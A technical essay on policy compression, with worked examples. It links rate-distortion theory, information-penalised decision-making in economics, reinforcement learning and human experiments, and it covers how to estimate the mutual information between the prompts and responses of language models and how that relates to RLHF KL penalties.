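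In the second simulation the optimal policy needed 3 bits, and the limit was lower for the first 200 rounds (the paper gives it as 2 bits in one place and 1 bit in another). The limited agents' losses grew steadily, as the theory predicts. When the limit rose to 3 bits, the better clustering scheme almost stopped losing reward, so it had learned the right policy before it could carry it out. In the third simulation every context had a different best arm, and the optimal policy needed 4 bits, the full entropy of the context. No lasting compression was therefore possible, and the clustering version that explored more did best in the long run. Each curve summarises only five runs.

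The rate for the clustering scheme leaves out the communication needed to send the controller each cluster's policy. This overhead is small when many agents share it and the policies change rarely, so the decision-maker sends new policies only after its target has moved far enough.

### The cost of a single response

With only one prompt and one response, there is no block to average over, but shared randomness can serve much the same purpose. Suppose a sender sees prompt x, and a receiver must obtain one response drawn from π(·|x). Both know the prior q and share a random seed, which they use to generate the same infinite list of independent draws from q. The sender then transmits the position of one entry.

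The ratio w = π(y|x)/q(y) is how many times more likely a response is under the policy than under the prior. Loosely, finding such a response in the list takes about w tries, so specifying its position takes about log₂ w bits. The average of log₂ w over the policy's responses is KL(π(·|x)‖q).

To make the chosen response follow π exactly, the seed also gives each entry an arrival time, with independent exponential gaps between entries. The sender picks the entry with the smallest arrival time divided by w. If K is its position, the average of log₂ K is at most the KL divergence in bits plus 1. Encoding K so that the receiver can tell where it ends adds a term that grows only logarithmically with the divergence.

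Averaged over prompts, the main part of the message length is I(X;Y) + KL(m‖q), which is the KL penalty from the training objective. If the prior q is the marginal m, the average length is the mutual information plus the overhead. Any other prior adds KL(m‖q). No scheme can average fewer than I(X;Y) bits, because the seed is independent of the prompt and so any information about the prompt in the response must have come through the message.

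For the policy that names a random city whatever the question, with its own marginal as the prior, w is 1 for every city. The sender therefore always picks the first entry and doesn't need to send a message, whereas naming the sampled city would take 1.58 bits. For the always-correct policy, the method does worse than a simple code for the three city names, which averages 1.67 bits. The sender transmits the position of the first correct city in the list, which takes 2.8 bits on average with the best fixed code for positions. The overhead matters less when the policy spreads its probability over many acceptable responses and the KL divergence is large.

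## Earlier research that made the connection

Decades passed before researchers used Shannon's rate-distortion function to describe how people and machines choose actions. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea of a decision-maker as a channel to the cyberneticists Ashby and Wiener. For earlier uses of rate-distortion theory itself, it cites the economist Christopher Sims, and Tishby and Polani, who worked on sequences of actions.

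### Rational inattention in economics

People have access to far more economic data than they use. *Implications of Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2003) models a person as a channel of finite capacity, so their actions can reflect only a limited number of bits of information about the state of the economy. The person chooses what to attend to within that limit. Sims wanted to explain why economic behaviour responds to news slowly and with apparent noise.

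His models run over many periods, but a one-step case shows the same effect. Suppose the right action is a Gaussian variable and the loss is squared error. With one bit per decision, the best policy moves on average only 75% of the way from the mean to the right action, with some random error. Someone following this policy would appear to underreact and be slightly erratic, even though they are making the best use of the one bit.

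Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to a choice from a finite list. Their decision-maker doesn't know the options' values but can choose any signal about them, with a penalty of λ per nat of mutual information between signal and values. Distinguishing two signals that lead to the same choice adds to the penalty without improving the choice, so the best signal amounts to a recommendation of one option, and the signal drops out of the problem. If x stands for the true values and y for the option chosen, the penalty is λ I(X;Y), so the optimal choice probabilities follow the exponential solution, with the marginal m(y) as prior and β equal to 1/λ.

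Economists had long used the logit model, a similar rule without the weights m(y). Matějka and McKay recover it when the options look alike in advance, because the weights are then equal.

The weights matter when two options are duplicates. Suppose a car and a bus look equally promising in advance and turn out equally good today. The logit rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If a second, identical bus line opens, the rule gives each of the three options 1/3, so the probability of taking a bus rises to 2/3 although the buses are no better. With optimal weights, the two bus lines share the weight that the single one had, and the probability of taking a bus stays at 1/2.

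### Ortega and Braun's fixed prior

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012; journal version 2013), Ortega and Braun use ideas from physics to derive the exponential formula. They treat a decision-maker as a thermodynamic machine that changes state when it computes. Its behaviour maximises a "free energy", in which utility replaces internal energy and an entropy term penalises computation. They derive the free energy from axioms and recover ordinary utility maximisation when the penalty is ignored.

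In Genewein and colleagues' restatement of the theory, the decision-maker starts with a prior over actions, observes the state of the world and moves to a new distribution. The theory penalises this change by the KL divergence between the two distributions. The prior is given, so this is the fixed-prior problem. Bayes' rule is a special case, because the optimal distribution is the Bayesian posterior when the actions are hypotheses, the utility is the log-likelihood of the data and β is 1.

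Genewein and colleagues also connect the KL penalty to search time. Suppose the decision-maker can only draw candidate actions from the prior and accept each one with probability exp(β(r − T)), where T is at least the highest reward available. The accepted actions follow the exponential solution exactly, and the average number of draws per accepted action is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. In the capitals example with a uniform prior, β = 5 and T = 1, the average is about 3.5 draws, and the lower bound is 2.6. A KL penalty can therefore represent a limit on search time even when there is no communication link.

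### Optimising the prior: a recommender system

Genewein and colleagues optimise the prior, which turns the KL penalty into the mutual information, and state that the result is the rate-distortion problem. Leibfried and Grau-Moya, two of the four authors, later wrote the 2019 papers on reinforcement learning that use the same penalty.

They illustrate the theory with a shop's recommender system, which suggests another product based on which of 13 items a customer bought. The items fall into four categories (computers, small appliances, fruit and baking) and two super-categories (electronics and food). The best specific suggestion, such as a laptop sleeve for someone who bought a laptop, has a utility of 3. The best-seller in the right category has a utility of 2.2, and the best-seller in the right super-category 1.6.

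The numbers below assume that the 13 purchases are equally common and that an unrelated suggestion has zero utility. The score is expected utility minus 1/β times the rate, with β = 1.3, the value Genewein and colleagues use for their main illustration.

| Policy | Expected utility | Rate (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food best-seller for everyone | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Best-seller of the super-category | 1.60 | 0.69 | 1.07 |
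| Best-seller of the category | 2.20 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Best specific product | 3.00 | 2.46 | 1.11 |
| Optimal policy | 2.05 | 0.94 | 1.33 |

The first four policies are deterministic, and at this β the category best-seller policy scores highest among them. The optimal policy is random, making its most likely suggestion between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the purchase. The randomness reduces the mutual information enough to outweigh the lost utility.

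For ten of the 13 purchases, the favourite is a category best-seller. The exceptions are baking soda, baker's yeast and muffin cups, the last three on the list. Flour is an ideal suggestion for both yeast and muffin cups, so one specific product serves both. Genewein and colleagues also note that the fruit best-seller suits buyers of pancake mix as well as the baking best-seller does. That leaves baking soda on its own, and for a group of one, suggesting its best match, vinegar, takes no more information than suggesting the baking best-seller and has a higher utility.

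Genewein and colleagues call this grouping "abstraction". The system has no information that a laptop and a monitor are similar, but it treats them alike because the same suggestion works for both. As β rises, the policy moves in sharp steps from one suggestion for everyone, then to broad groups, and finally to specific products. Between steps, the set of suggestions stays the same, but the choice among them becomes less random.

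They report that the penalised objective rises with β in this sweep, but not monotonically, which can't be right for exact solutions. Keeping the same policy at a higher β leaves its reward unchanged and reduces its penalty, so the best attainable value of the objective can never fall as β rises. Any dip in their curve therefore probably comes from iterations that stopped before reaching the optimum.

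A second example puts a separate limit on perception. An animal senses the size of another animal and decides whether to ambush it, sneak up on it, hunt it in some more specialised way, or flee. Genewein and colleagues compared a hand-made sensor, which reports the true size plus noise, with one optimised for reward. Both carried about 2 bits. The optimised sensor distinguished small animals from one another and medium animals from large ones, but not large animals from one another, since the right response to all of them is to flee. When information in perception was penalised more heavily, it mainly separated large animals from the rest. Genewein and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm finds the best solution with two channels in a row, though there is such a guarantee for a single channel.

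### Experiments on people

Lai and Gershman use the name "policy compression" for the idea that people keep the mutual information between states and actions low. In a typical experiment, a person sees one of several images, presses one of several keys and learns from feedback which key is right. The experimenter decides how often each image appears, so p(x) doesn't depend on the person's behaviour, as the theory requires.

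The theory makes the testable prediction that mistakes are more frequent when the correct action is less common overall, because the weights m(y) favour common actions. Suppose three images are equally frequent, two of them share the correct key A, and the third needs key B. A correct press has a reward of 1. At β = 2, the optimal policy under the information penalty makes mistakes on about 5% of trials with an A image and 26% of trials with the B image. With a fixed uniform prior, the error rate would be 12% for every image.

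Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human Decision Making Balances Reward Maximization and Policy Compression*, found that people leaned towards actions that were common overall across a set of tasks. This bias was stronger when several images shared a correct action and when people had more images to remember. Time pressure also strengthened the bias, and it lowered the estimated mutual information. Models without compression did not account for the results.

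These findings are evidence that people save information by reusing common actions, but weaker evidence that a limit on information is the cause, because a limit on memory could produce much the same data. Someone who forgot the rule for an image a quarter of the time, and then pressed whichever key had been right most often, would make about 25% errors on the B image and none on the others, which is hard to distinguish from the 26% and 5% above. A limit on time could also produce similar data, if people consider habitual actions first and sometimes run out of time before reaching a better one.

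One reply is that researchers compared the theory with rival models, though this rules out only the rivals they tried. Another is that time and memory may be how the brain limits the rate, in which case they don't compete with the theory. Lai and Gershman take this view of time, and predicted the effect of time pressure from the hypothesis that people gradually decode a compressed representation of the action. Genewein and colleagues make a similar link with their rejection-sampling argument. But if many mechanisms count as a rate limit, a good fit is weaker evidence about any one of them.

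Changing how often each image appears would better distinguish the explanations. Suppose each of three images has a different correct key. As with the capitals, a perfect policy has a far lower rate when one image makes up nearly all the trials than when all three are equally common, but the person must still remember three rules. A pure rate limit therefore allows nearly perfect performance when one image dominates, while a limit on the number of remembered rules might not.

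Changing people's pay would help distinguish a fixed limit on the rate from a fixed penalty per nat. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so someone who faces a fixed penalty should then use more information if there is reward left to gain, whereas someone already at a fixed limit cannot.

### Compressing what an agent learns

Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy instead use rate-distortion theory to study how much an agent needs to learn about an environment it doesn't yet know. The 2022 survey by Arumugam and colleagues sets this research beside the work on policies as channels. The source in policy compression is the current state, which the agent sees, while in Arumugam and Van Roy's work it is the environment itself, including rewards and effects of actions that the agent doesn't know.

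The agent has a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it with experience. Let M* be the true environment and M̃ a simplified version of it. At the start of episode k, the agent looks for the simplification that solves

R_k(D) = min I_k(M*;M̃), subject to an expected distortion of at most D,

where I_k is the mutual information under the agent's current beliefs. One of their distortion measures takes the optimal long-run value of each action in each of the two environments and squares the largest difference between them. The agent then explores in order to learn M̃, which takes fewer bits than learning M*.

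The capitals example shows how much the information a system has to learn can differ from the rate of its responses. Suppose a system has a list of the three cities but no information about which country each belongs to. If the six possible pairings are equally likely, it has to learn ln 6, or 1.79 nats, once. After that, answering correctly has a rate of 1.10 nats per prompt. A system that always gives the generic answer has to learn nothing about the pairings, and its responses have a rate of zero.

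Arumugam and colleagues give a bound on the expected reward lost while learning over K episodes of H steps each:

expected loss ≤ √(Γ K R₁(D)) + 2K(H+1)√D,

where Γ is a finite constant. The first term is the cost of exploring, and it shrinks when there is less to learn. The second is the cost of settling for a simplified environment, and it grows in direct proportion to the number of episodes. Raising D lowers the first term and raises the second, so an agent with little time to learn can afford a cruder target.

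In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm for the one-step case. The agent samples several possible environments from its beliefs. It then uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute the channel from environments to actions that maximises expected reward minus λ times the mutual information between the two, measured in nats. Finally, it picks one of the sampled environments at random and draws an action from the channel's distribution for that environment. At λ = 0 this is Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method in which the agent takes the best action for one randomly sampled environment.

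They tested it on three slot-machine arms, with Gaussian beliefs about the arms' average rewards centred at −1, 0 and 1. At low λ, the agent behaved like Thompson sampling and tried all three arms. As λ rose, it dropped the worst arm, then the middle one, until it always chose the best. At still higher λ, its choices spread out again until they were uniform.

The return to uniform choice is suboptimal under the stated objective. Always choosing the best arm and choosing uniformly both have a rate of zero, but their expected rewards are 1 and 0 respectively, so uniform choice does worse at every λ. The likely cause is that the algorithm starts from a uniform distribution and stops after a set number of updates, each of which changes little when λ is large. After n updates, the probability of an arm is roughly proportional to exp(n × its expected reward / λ), so the distribution approaches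 uniform as λ grows.

Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) extend the method to neural networks in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent solves a new compression problem at every step, after it has seen the current state. The source is the agent's uncertain knowledge of each action's value, and the distortion is the squared difference between the best action's value and the chosen action's value. The penalty therefore does not limit how much the action reveals about the state, which is the quantity that policy compression restricts.

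### Who should get the credit

Tutunov and colleagues credit two earlier works with rigorously analysing the information-penalised problem and pointing out that it is equivalent to rate-distortion. One is the 2019 paper by Grau-Moya and colleagues, which poses the problem. The other, as listed in their references, is *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* by Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), which addresses a different problem.

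Tschannen and colleagues study methods for learning useful features from unlabelled images. These methods train a network to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between two views of an image, such as the top and bottom halves of a handwritten digit. Their problem has no policy or reward, and mutual information is maximised rather than penalised. They doubt that mutual information explains why the methods work, because training still improved the features when they used invertible networks, which cannot change the true mutual information.

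Genewein and colleagues stated the equivalence in 2015, and their paper is the better reference for one-step decisions. Matějka and McKay published the same optimal policy in economics that year, and both papers built on Sims's work. Leibfried and Grau-Moya's 2019 paper would be a suitable second reference for reinforcement learning.

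## Computing the optimal policy and estimating the rate

Under the information penalty, the optimal policy and its prior must satisfy two equations at once:

π(y|x) = q(y) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y) exp(βr(x,y)),

q(y) = Σₓ p(x) π(y|x).

The first equation gives the best policy for a given prior, and the second gives the best prior for a given policy. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, alternates between the two. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to separate 1972 papers by Blahut and Arimoto, and note that it is computationally feasible when the channel's outputs are discrete.

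### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

1. Choose β and a starting prior q(y) that gives every response some probability. A uniform prior will do.
2. For each prompt, compute the policy from the current prior with the first equation.
3. Replace the prior with the marginal of that policy, using the second equation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective is close enough to its maximum.

Step 2 maximises the objective over the policy with the prior fixed, and step 3 maximises it over the prior with the policy fixed, so neither step can lower the objective.

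Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that after M iterations the objective falls short of its maximum by at most a constant divided by M, which is a rate of O(1/M). (They prove this for the same updates inside a Bellman equation, which adds future rewards to r. With no future rewards, it is the one-step problem.) Their proof first shows that the shortfall at each iteration is at most 1/β times the average of

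log [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)],

where the average is over prompts and the optimal policy's responses. When we add these bounds over M iterations, every intermediate policy cancels, and only the log-ratio of the last policy to the first remains. The last policy's probabilities are at most 1, so the total shortfall is at most 1/β times the largest value of log(1/π₀(y|x)) for each prompt, averaged over prompts, where π₀ is the starting policy. The shortfall never grows from one iteration to the next, so the latest one is at most the total divided by M. With K responses and a uniform start, this gives ln K/(βM).

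The bound is infinite if the starting policy gives a response zero probability, and no later update can make that probability positive. Suppose we start the capitals example at β = 4 with all the prior probability on the generic answer. The policy then always gives the generic answer, so its marginal is the prior we started with and nothing changes. Both equations hold, but the objective is 0.6 when it could be 0.734. Satisfying the two equations is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be optimal.

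### The capitals example solved

The three cities play identical roles in the example, so some optimal prior gives them equal probability. If g is the prior probability of the generic answer, Z is the same for every prompt:

Z = (1 − g)(e^β + 2)/3 + g e^(0.6β).

With the best policy for this prior, the objective is (1/β) log Z. Since Z is linear in g, its maximum is at g = 1 when e^(0.6β) is larger than (e^β + 2)/3, and at g = 0 when it is smaller. The two expressions are equal at β ≈ 2.28.

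| β | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Generic answer | Expected reward | Rate (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.28 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Just above 2.28 | 0.83 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.965 | 0.92 | 0.734 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.987 | 1.02 | 0.783 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 1.10 | 0.890 |

With the prior fixed at uniform, by contrast, the policy still gave the generic answer 12% of the time at β = 5.

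According to the survey by Arumugam and colleagues, rate-limited policies computed with variants of this algorithm tend to be more random at very low rates and to approach the highest-reward policy gradually as the rate rises. The capitals example follows that pattern above the threshold. Below it, the policy is deterministic because one safe answer suits every prompt.

The algorithm reaches these solutions step by step. At β = 4, starting from a uniform prior, it proceeds as follows.

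| Iteration | Prior probability of the generic answer | Objective with the best policy for that prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.723 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.728 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.734 |

The objective in the first row, 0.707, is the highest any policy can reach while the prior stays uniform. After four iterations the objective is about 0.007 below the optimum, far less than the guaranteed bound of 0.09. Each iteration multiplies the odds of the generic answer against the cities by 0.58, so its probability shrinks geometrically but never reaches exactly zero.

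Convergence is much slower near the threshold. At β = 2.3 the same odds shrink by only 0.4% per iteration, and the generic answer takes about 845 iterations to fall below 1%. But the objective is within 0.0005 of its maximum from the first iteration. A program that stops when the objective stops improving would therefore report a policy that gives the generic answer about a quarter of the time, when the optimal policy never gives it. The O(1/M) guarantee applies only to the objective, so anyone studying which responses a policy uses needs a stricter stopping rule.

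### Why an optimal prior drops responses

Steps 2 and 3 together multiply the prior probability of each response by

c(y) = Σₓ p(x) exp(βr(x,y)) / Z(x).

For each prompt, Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) under the current prior, so c(y) measures how well response y does compared with that average. Prior probability rises for responses with c(y) above 1 and falls for those with c(y) below 1.

The same factor, c(y), determines how the objective responds to changes in the prior. Moving a small amount ε of probability to response y, taken from all responses in proportion to their current probabilities, changes the objective by about (ε/β)(c(y) − 1). When c(y) is below 1, taking probability away from y raises the objective. If c(y) is still below 1 when y has no probability left, the optimal prior excludes y. An optimal prior therefore has c(y) = 1 for every response it uses and c(y) ≤ 1 for every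 other response.

The always-generic policy fails this test at β = 4. Under that policy, c is 1 for the generic answer but 1.71 for each city, so moving some probability to the cities would help. At the optimum, c is 1 for each city and 0.58 for the generic answer, which is the factor that multiplied its odds at each iteration.

The factor c(y) also provides a stopping rule, because for any current prior the objective is within (1/β) log c_max of its maximum, where c_max is the largest c(y). For the uniform prior at β = 4, this bound is 0.027, which happens to equal the exact shortfall.

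With a fixed prior q, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that q does, however poor the response. The penalty contains the term π(y|x) log [π(y|x)/q(y)], and when π(y|x) is close to zero and q(y) is not, the logarithm is very negative. Adding a little probability to y then lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward. With an optimised prior, q(y) is the policy's average probability of y over prompts, so it shrinks along with π(y|x). The ratio π(y|x)/q(y) stays at exp(βr(x,y))/Z(x), and the advantage of adding probability to y disappears.

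When there are many possible responses, an optimal policy can drop most of them. With n prompts, some optimal policy uses at most n different responses, because the prior affects the objective only through the n values of Z(x), and a mixture of n responses is always enough to produce the best combination of those values. With 50,000 prompts, for example, 50,000 responses are enough, however many texts are possible.

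### Estimating the rate of a language model

Blahut-Arimoto has to list every possible response, so it can't be used for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10^470 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. A developer can still estimate the rate of an existing policy by sampling from it.

The numerator in the rate's log-ratio, log [π(y|x)/m(y)], is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the response. The denominator is harder to compute because it is the average probability of that same response over all prompts, including unrelated ones.

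A batch of prompts can stand in for the full set. We draw N prompts independently from p(x), sample one response to each, and score every response under every prompt. We then compare the probability of response yᵢ under its own prompt xᵢ with its average probability over the batch. The average can include the response's own prompt or leave it out, which gives two estimates:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ log { π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / [(1/N) Σⱼ π(yᵢ|xⱼ)] },

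U = (1/N) Σᵢ log { π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / [(1/(N−1)) Σ_{j≠i} π(yᵢ|xⱼ)] }.

Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) show in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the mutual information is at least the expected value of L and at most the expected value of U. These bounds hold on average over many batches, so estimates from a single batch can violate either one.

U is an upper bound because the average over the other prompts in the batch does not depend on xᵢ and so acts as a prompt-independent prior.

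For a given batch of N prompts, the expected value of L is the rate the policy would have if those prompts were the only ones and were equally likely. Averaged over batches, this is at most the rate under the full prompt distribution, because a response can help to identify the batch as well as the prompt within it. L can never exceed log N, because identifying one of N equally likely prompts takes at most log N nats.

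For the optimal policy at β = 4 in the capitals example, whose true rate is 0.92 nats, the expected values are as follows.

| Batch size N | L (own prompt included) | U (own prompt left out) | log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.53 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 2.08 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 3.47 |

The bounds tighten quickly because the rate is low and there are only three prompts. U can be very loose for policies whose responses depend more strongly on the prompt. For the always-correct policy, the expected value of U is infinite at any batch size, because a batch may contain only one question about Kenya, and the policy then gives "Nairobi" zero probability under every other prompt in the batch.

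Poole and colleagues tested such estimates on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose true mutual information they could calculate. When the mutual information was high and the batch small, L varied little from batch to batch but was far too low. U had large bias and large variance when the batch was too small. No method they considered had both low bias and low variance in that regime.

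They also propose an intermediate estimator, whose denominator mixes the batch average, with weight α, and a separate approximation to m(y), with weight 1 − α. A further term keeps the estimate a lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate's upper limit rises from log N to log(N/α), an increase of 4.6 nats at α = 0.01, but its variance also rises. For a language model, the separate approximation could be a second model trained on the responses without their prompts.

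### The cost of scoring

Computing L requires scoring each response under every prompt, so a batch of N prompts and N responses takes N² scorings. Sampling the responses already provides the N scores under their own prompts, but the rest require further runs of the model. With a batch of 64, L takes 4,096 scorings and can't exceed 4.2 nats. For L to reach R nats, the batch must contain at least e^R prompts, so the number of scorings grows as e^(2R) and is nearly 500 million at 10 nats.

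Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use this kind of cross-scoring to monitor language-model agents during reinforcement learning. They score the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. Their main training set-up has 8 prompts and 16 samples of reasoning per prompt, so scoring every sample under every prompt gives a table of 1,024 entries. They write that the method needs no additional inference pass. This can't be right for the whole table, because generating the samples gives only the 128 scores under their own prompts.

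Wang and colleagues measure retrieval accuracy, the share of reasoning samples that are more probable under their own prompt than under any other in the batch. If the reasoning did not depend on the prompt, the accuracy would be 1/P, or 1.56% for 64 prompts. Retrieval accuracy is easy to interpret, but it is not in nats and does not reflect how much more probable a sample is under its own prompt than under the others. They also compute L on whole samples, and use versions that divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. Dividing by length makes long and short samples easier to compare, but the result is no longer a bound on the rate.

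They caution that these are proxies and should not be read as exact mutual information unless the scoring model matches the policy that produced the text. A developer can easily cause a mismatch by accident, for example by sampling at a low temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable still, but scoring with the model's unadjusted probabilities. L is then still a lower bound, because Poole and colleagues' proof allows any scoring function, but U can fall below the true rate.

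### Impossible rates and saturated ones

The rate can't exceed the entropy of the prompt, so for a training set of 50,000 distinct prompts it is at most ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats (15.6 bits), however long the responses are. Any larger figure must be the value of a different quantity.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares language models by how much more probable a response is after its prompt than after an empty prompt. The average log-ratio, listed in a column labelled "MI", ranges from about 38 to 112 nats for eight models on two sets of 10,000 prompts. If either set were the whole prompt distribution, the rate could be at most ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats.

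The discrepancy has two causes. First, the probability of a response after an empty prompt is not its average probability over the prompts in the set, so it acts as a fixed prior that may be far from the marginal. Second, the responses come from the datasets rather than the models, so the average is not even the KL divergence from the policy to that prior. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge both substitutions and use the figure mainly to compare models. When they replaced the empty prompt with an average over ten other prompts from the set for 26 models, the two versions had a correlation of 0.81. This supports using the empty prompt to rank models, but not treating the result as a rate.

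Leaving out a response's own prompt can also produce impossible estimates when the prompt set is small enough for a batch to contain every prompt exactly once. The average then never includes the prompt that produced the response, and U can rise far above the ceiling. The guarantee for U doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent draws, which would sometimes repeat a prompt. If the prompts are also equally likely, the denominator of L is exactly m(y), and the only remaining error in L comes from sampling the responses.

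We may learn little even from a correct estimate, because a long response often identifies its prompt. An answer about a particular contract or bug will usually mention details that no other prompt in the set contains. A log-ratio of 38 nats, taken from Oyama and colleagues' figures, means that a response is about 3 × 10^16 times more probable after its own prompt than after an empty one. If the response is no more probable after the other prompts in the set than after an empty one, its probabilities after 10,000 of them add up to a negligible fraction of its probability after its own prompt.

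The rate is then close to its maximum, and a large change in the number of ambiguous responses may alter it only slightly. Suppose there are 50,000 equally likely prompts, and that 99% of responses identify their prompt exactly while the rest narrow it down to ten equally likely candidates. The rate is 10.80 nats. If training reduced the 99% to 90%, ten times as many responses would be ambiguous, but the rate would fall by only 2%, to 10.59 nats. The change would be even harder to detect with a small batch. With 64 prompts, L would be near 4.2 nats both before and after.

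Retrieval accuracy doesn't always saturate. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, using a dozen ways of selecting the training data. Retrieval accuracy at each run's best point ranged from 0.36 to 0.91. Sokoban prompts differ mainly in grid layout, and much of the reasoning could apply to many layouts, so retrieval accuracy probably has more room to vary than it would with open-ended questions.

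When a policy's rate is near the ceiling, the penalty on the rate is almost constant. Making a response shorter, more polite or less accurate hardly changes the penalty as long as the response still identifies its prompt. The penalty falls substantially only when the same response becomes plausible for many prompts, like the generic answer in the capitals example. Researchers have seen some trained models drift towards such answers.

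## Choosing the prior, and why the usual RLHF penalty is different

Language-model developers rarely penalise the rate itself. They usually use a KL penalty that compares the policy with a prior conditioned on the prompt. Any KL penalty is large when the prior predicts the policy's responses badly. A prior conditioned on more of the prompt can predict more of the policy's behaviour, so the penalty discourages less of it.

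### How much of the prompt the prior sees

Split each prompt x into a part x₁ that the prior sees and a part x₂ that it doesn't. The policy sees both. The prior is now a conditional distribution q(y|x₁), and the policy's average behaviour for a given x₁ is

m(y|x₁) = Σ_{x₂} p(x₂|x₁) π(y|x₁,x₂).

The proof for a prior that sees nothing multiplied and divided by m(y) inside the logarithm. Here we do the same with m(y|x₁):

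log [π(y|x)/q(y|x₁)] = log [π(y|x)/m(y|x₁)] + log [m(y|x₁)/q(y|x₁)].

Averaging over prompts and responses gives

Σₓ p(x) KL(π(·|x)‖q(·|x₁)) = I(X₂;Y|X₁) + Σ_{x₁} p(x₁) KL(m(·|x₁)‖q(·|x₁)).

The first term on the right is the conditional mutual information between the hidden part of the prompt and the response, given the visible part. The second term measures the mismatch between the prior and m(y|x₁), and is zero when the two are equal. Optimising the prior therefore leaves only the conditional mutual information.

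This identity holds however much of the prompt the prior conditions on. If the prior conditions on none of it, x₁ is empty and m(y|x₁) is the ordinary marginal. If the prior conditions on the whole prompt, x₂ is empty and m(y|x₁) is the policy.

| What the prior sees | Best prior | Penalty with the best prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m(y) | I(X;Y) |
| Part of the prompt, x₁ | m(y\|x₁) | I(X₂;Y\|X₁) |
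| The whole prompt | π(y\|x) | 0 |

The penalties in the table never increase from one row to the next, because mutual information obeys a chain rule:

I(X;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).

The term I(X₁;Y) is what the policy saves when the prior can see x₁.

In the capitals example, suppose the prior can depend on whether the question is about Kenya, but must be the same for France and Japan. The always-correct policy has a mutual information of 1.10 nats. Of this, 0.64 nats concern whether the country is Kenya. The penalty now applies only to the remaining 0.46 nats, which separate France from Japan.

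The optimal policy also changes. It answers "Nairobi" to every question about Kenya at any β, because the prior for those questions can put all its probability on "Nairobi". For France and Japan, it switches from the generic answer to city names at a β of about 0.82. When the prior is not conditioned on anything, the switch happens at a β of 2.28.

Conditional mutual information can be positive even when the response alone reveals nothing about the part of the prompt hidden from the prior. Suppose a prompt contains a yes-or-no question and an instruction to give either the true answer or the opposite. Both instructions are equally common, and so are both true answers. Someone who sees only the word "yes" learns nothing about the instruction, but someone who also knows the question can work it out. If the prior is conditioned on the question but not the instruction, a policy that always obeys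 incurs a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

An optimised prior that sees the whole prompt leaves no penalty at all, so the best policy is the same at every β.

### A test of partial access

Galashov and colleagues ran the main experiments on priors that receive only part of the input. They trained simulated bodies to walk to a target, push a box to a target, or collect apples in a maze. In the basic version, the default policy (the learned prior) received only proprioception (joint angles and other readings from the body itself) and no information about the target, the box or the maze. The penalty therefore applied to the information each movement gave about the task, given the state of the body.

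The bodies were a jumping ball with 3 actuators, a quadruped with 8 and a humanoid with 21. The baseline agents used ordinary entropy regularisation instead of a learned default policy. Quadruped and humanoid agents with a learned default policy learned considerably faster when the reward was sparse, that is, given only when the agent reached a goal. Galashov and colleagues show this in learning curves from five runs per experiment and give no overall speed-up factor.

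In one comparison, the quadruped had to walk to a specified target out of one, two or three. The baseline's performance fell sharply as the number of targets rose, while the agent with the proprioceptive default policy still solved the task reliably. Galashov and colleagues suggest that the default policy soon learns to walk, which helps the agent explore the floor and find the target.

Their measurements along a single run fit this explanation. The KL divergence between the two policies was low while the quadruped walked from one target to the next. It spiked near each target, where the quadruped had to stop and turn, because a default policy that isn't given the target's position cannot predict the turn.

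Giving the default policy more information helped in only a few cases. Giving it the box's position helped in some box-pushing tasks, probably because walking to the box and pushing it is a sensible default wherever the box has to go.

The default policy made little or no difference with the jumping ball, or when dense rewards guided the agent at every step. In a dense-reward task with the humanoid, though, it sped up learning at first and later slowed it down. Weakening the penalty over time worked better in that task than a fixed penalty or the baseline.

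Another set of experiments included a default policy that received no input, so the prior was a single fixed distribution over actions. The agents played 30 first-person tasks, most of which need memory, and chose among 648 combinations of movements. An agent that learned this fixed prior did better than the baseline, whose prior was uniform over all 648 combinations. The learned prior put about 70% of its probability on moving forward and 10% on moving backward. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers returned to the small set of actions that people had picked by hand for these tasks. We would expect this from the nonsense responses in the capitals example, because a uniform prior does most harm when most of the options are useless.

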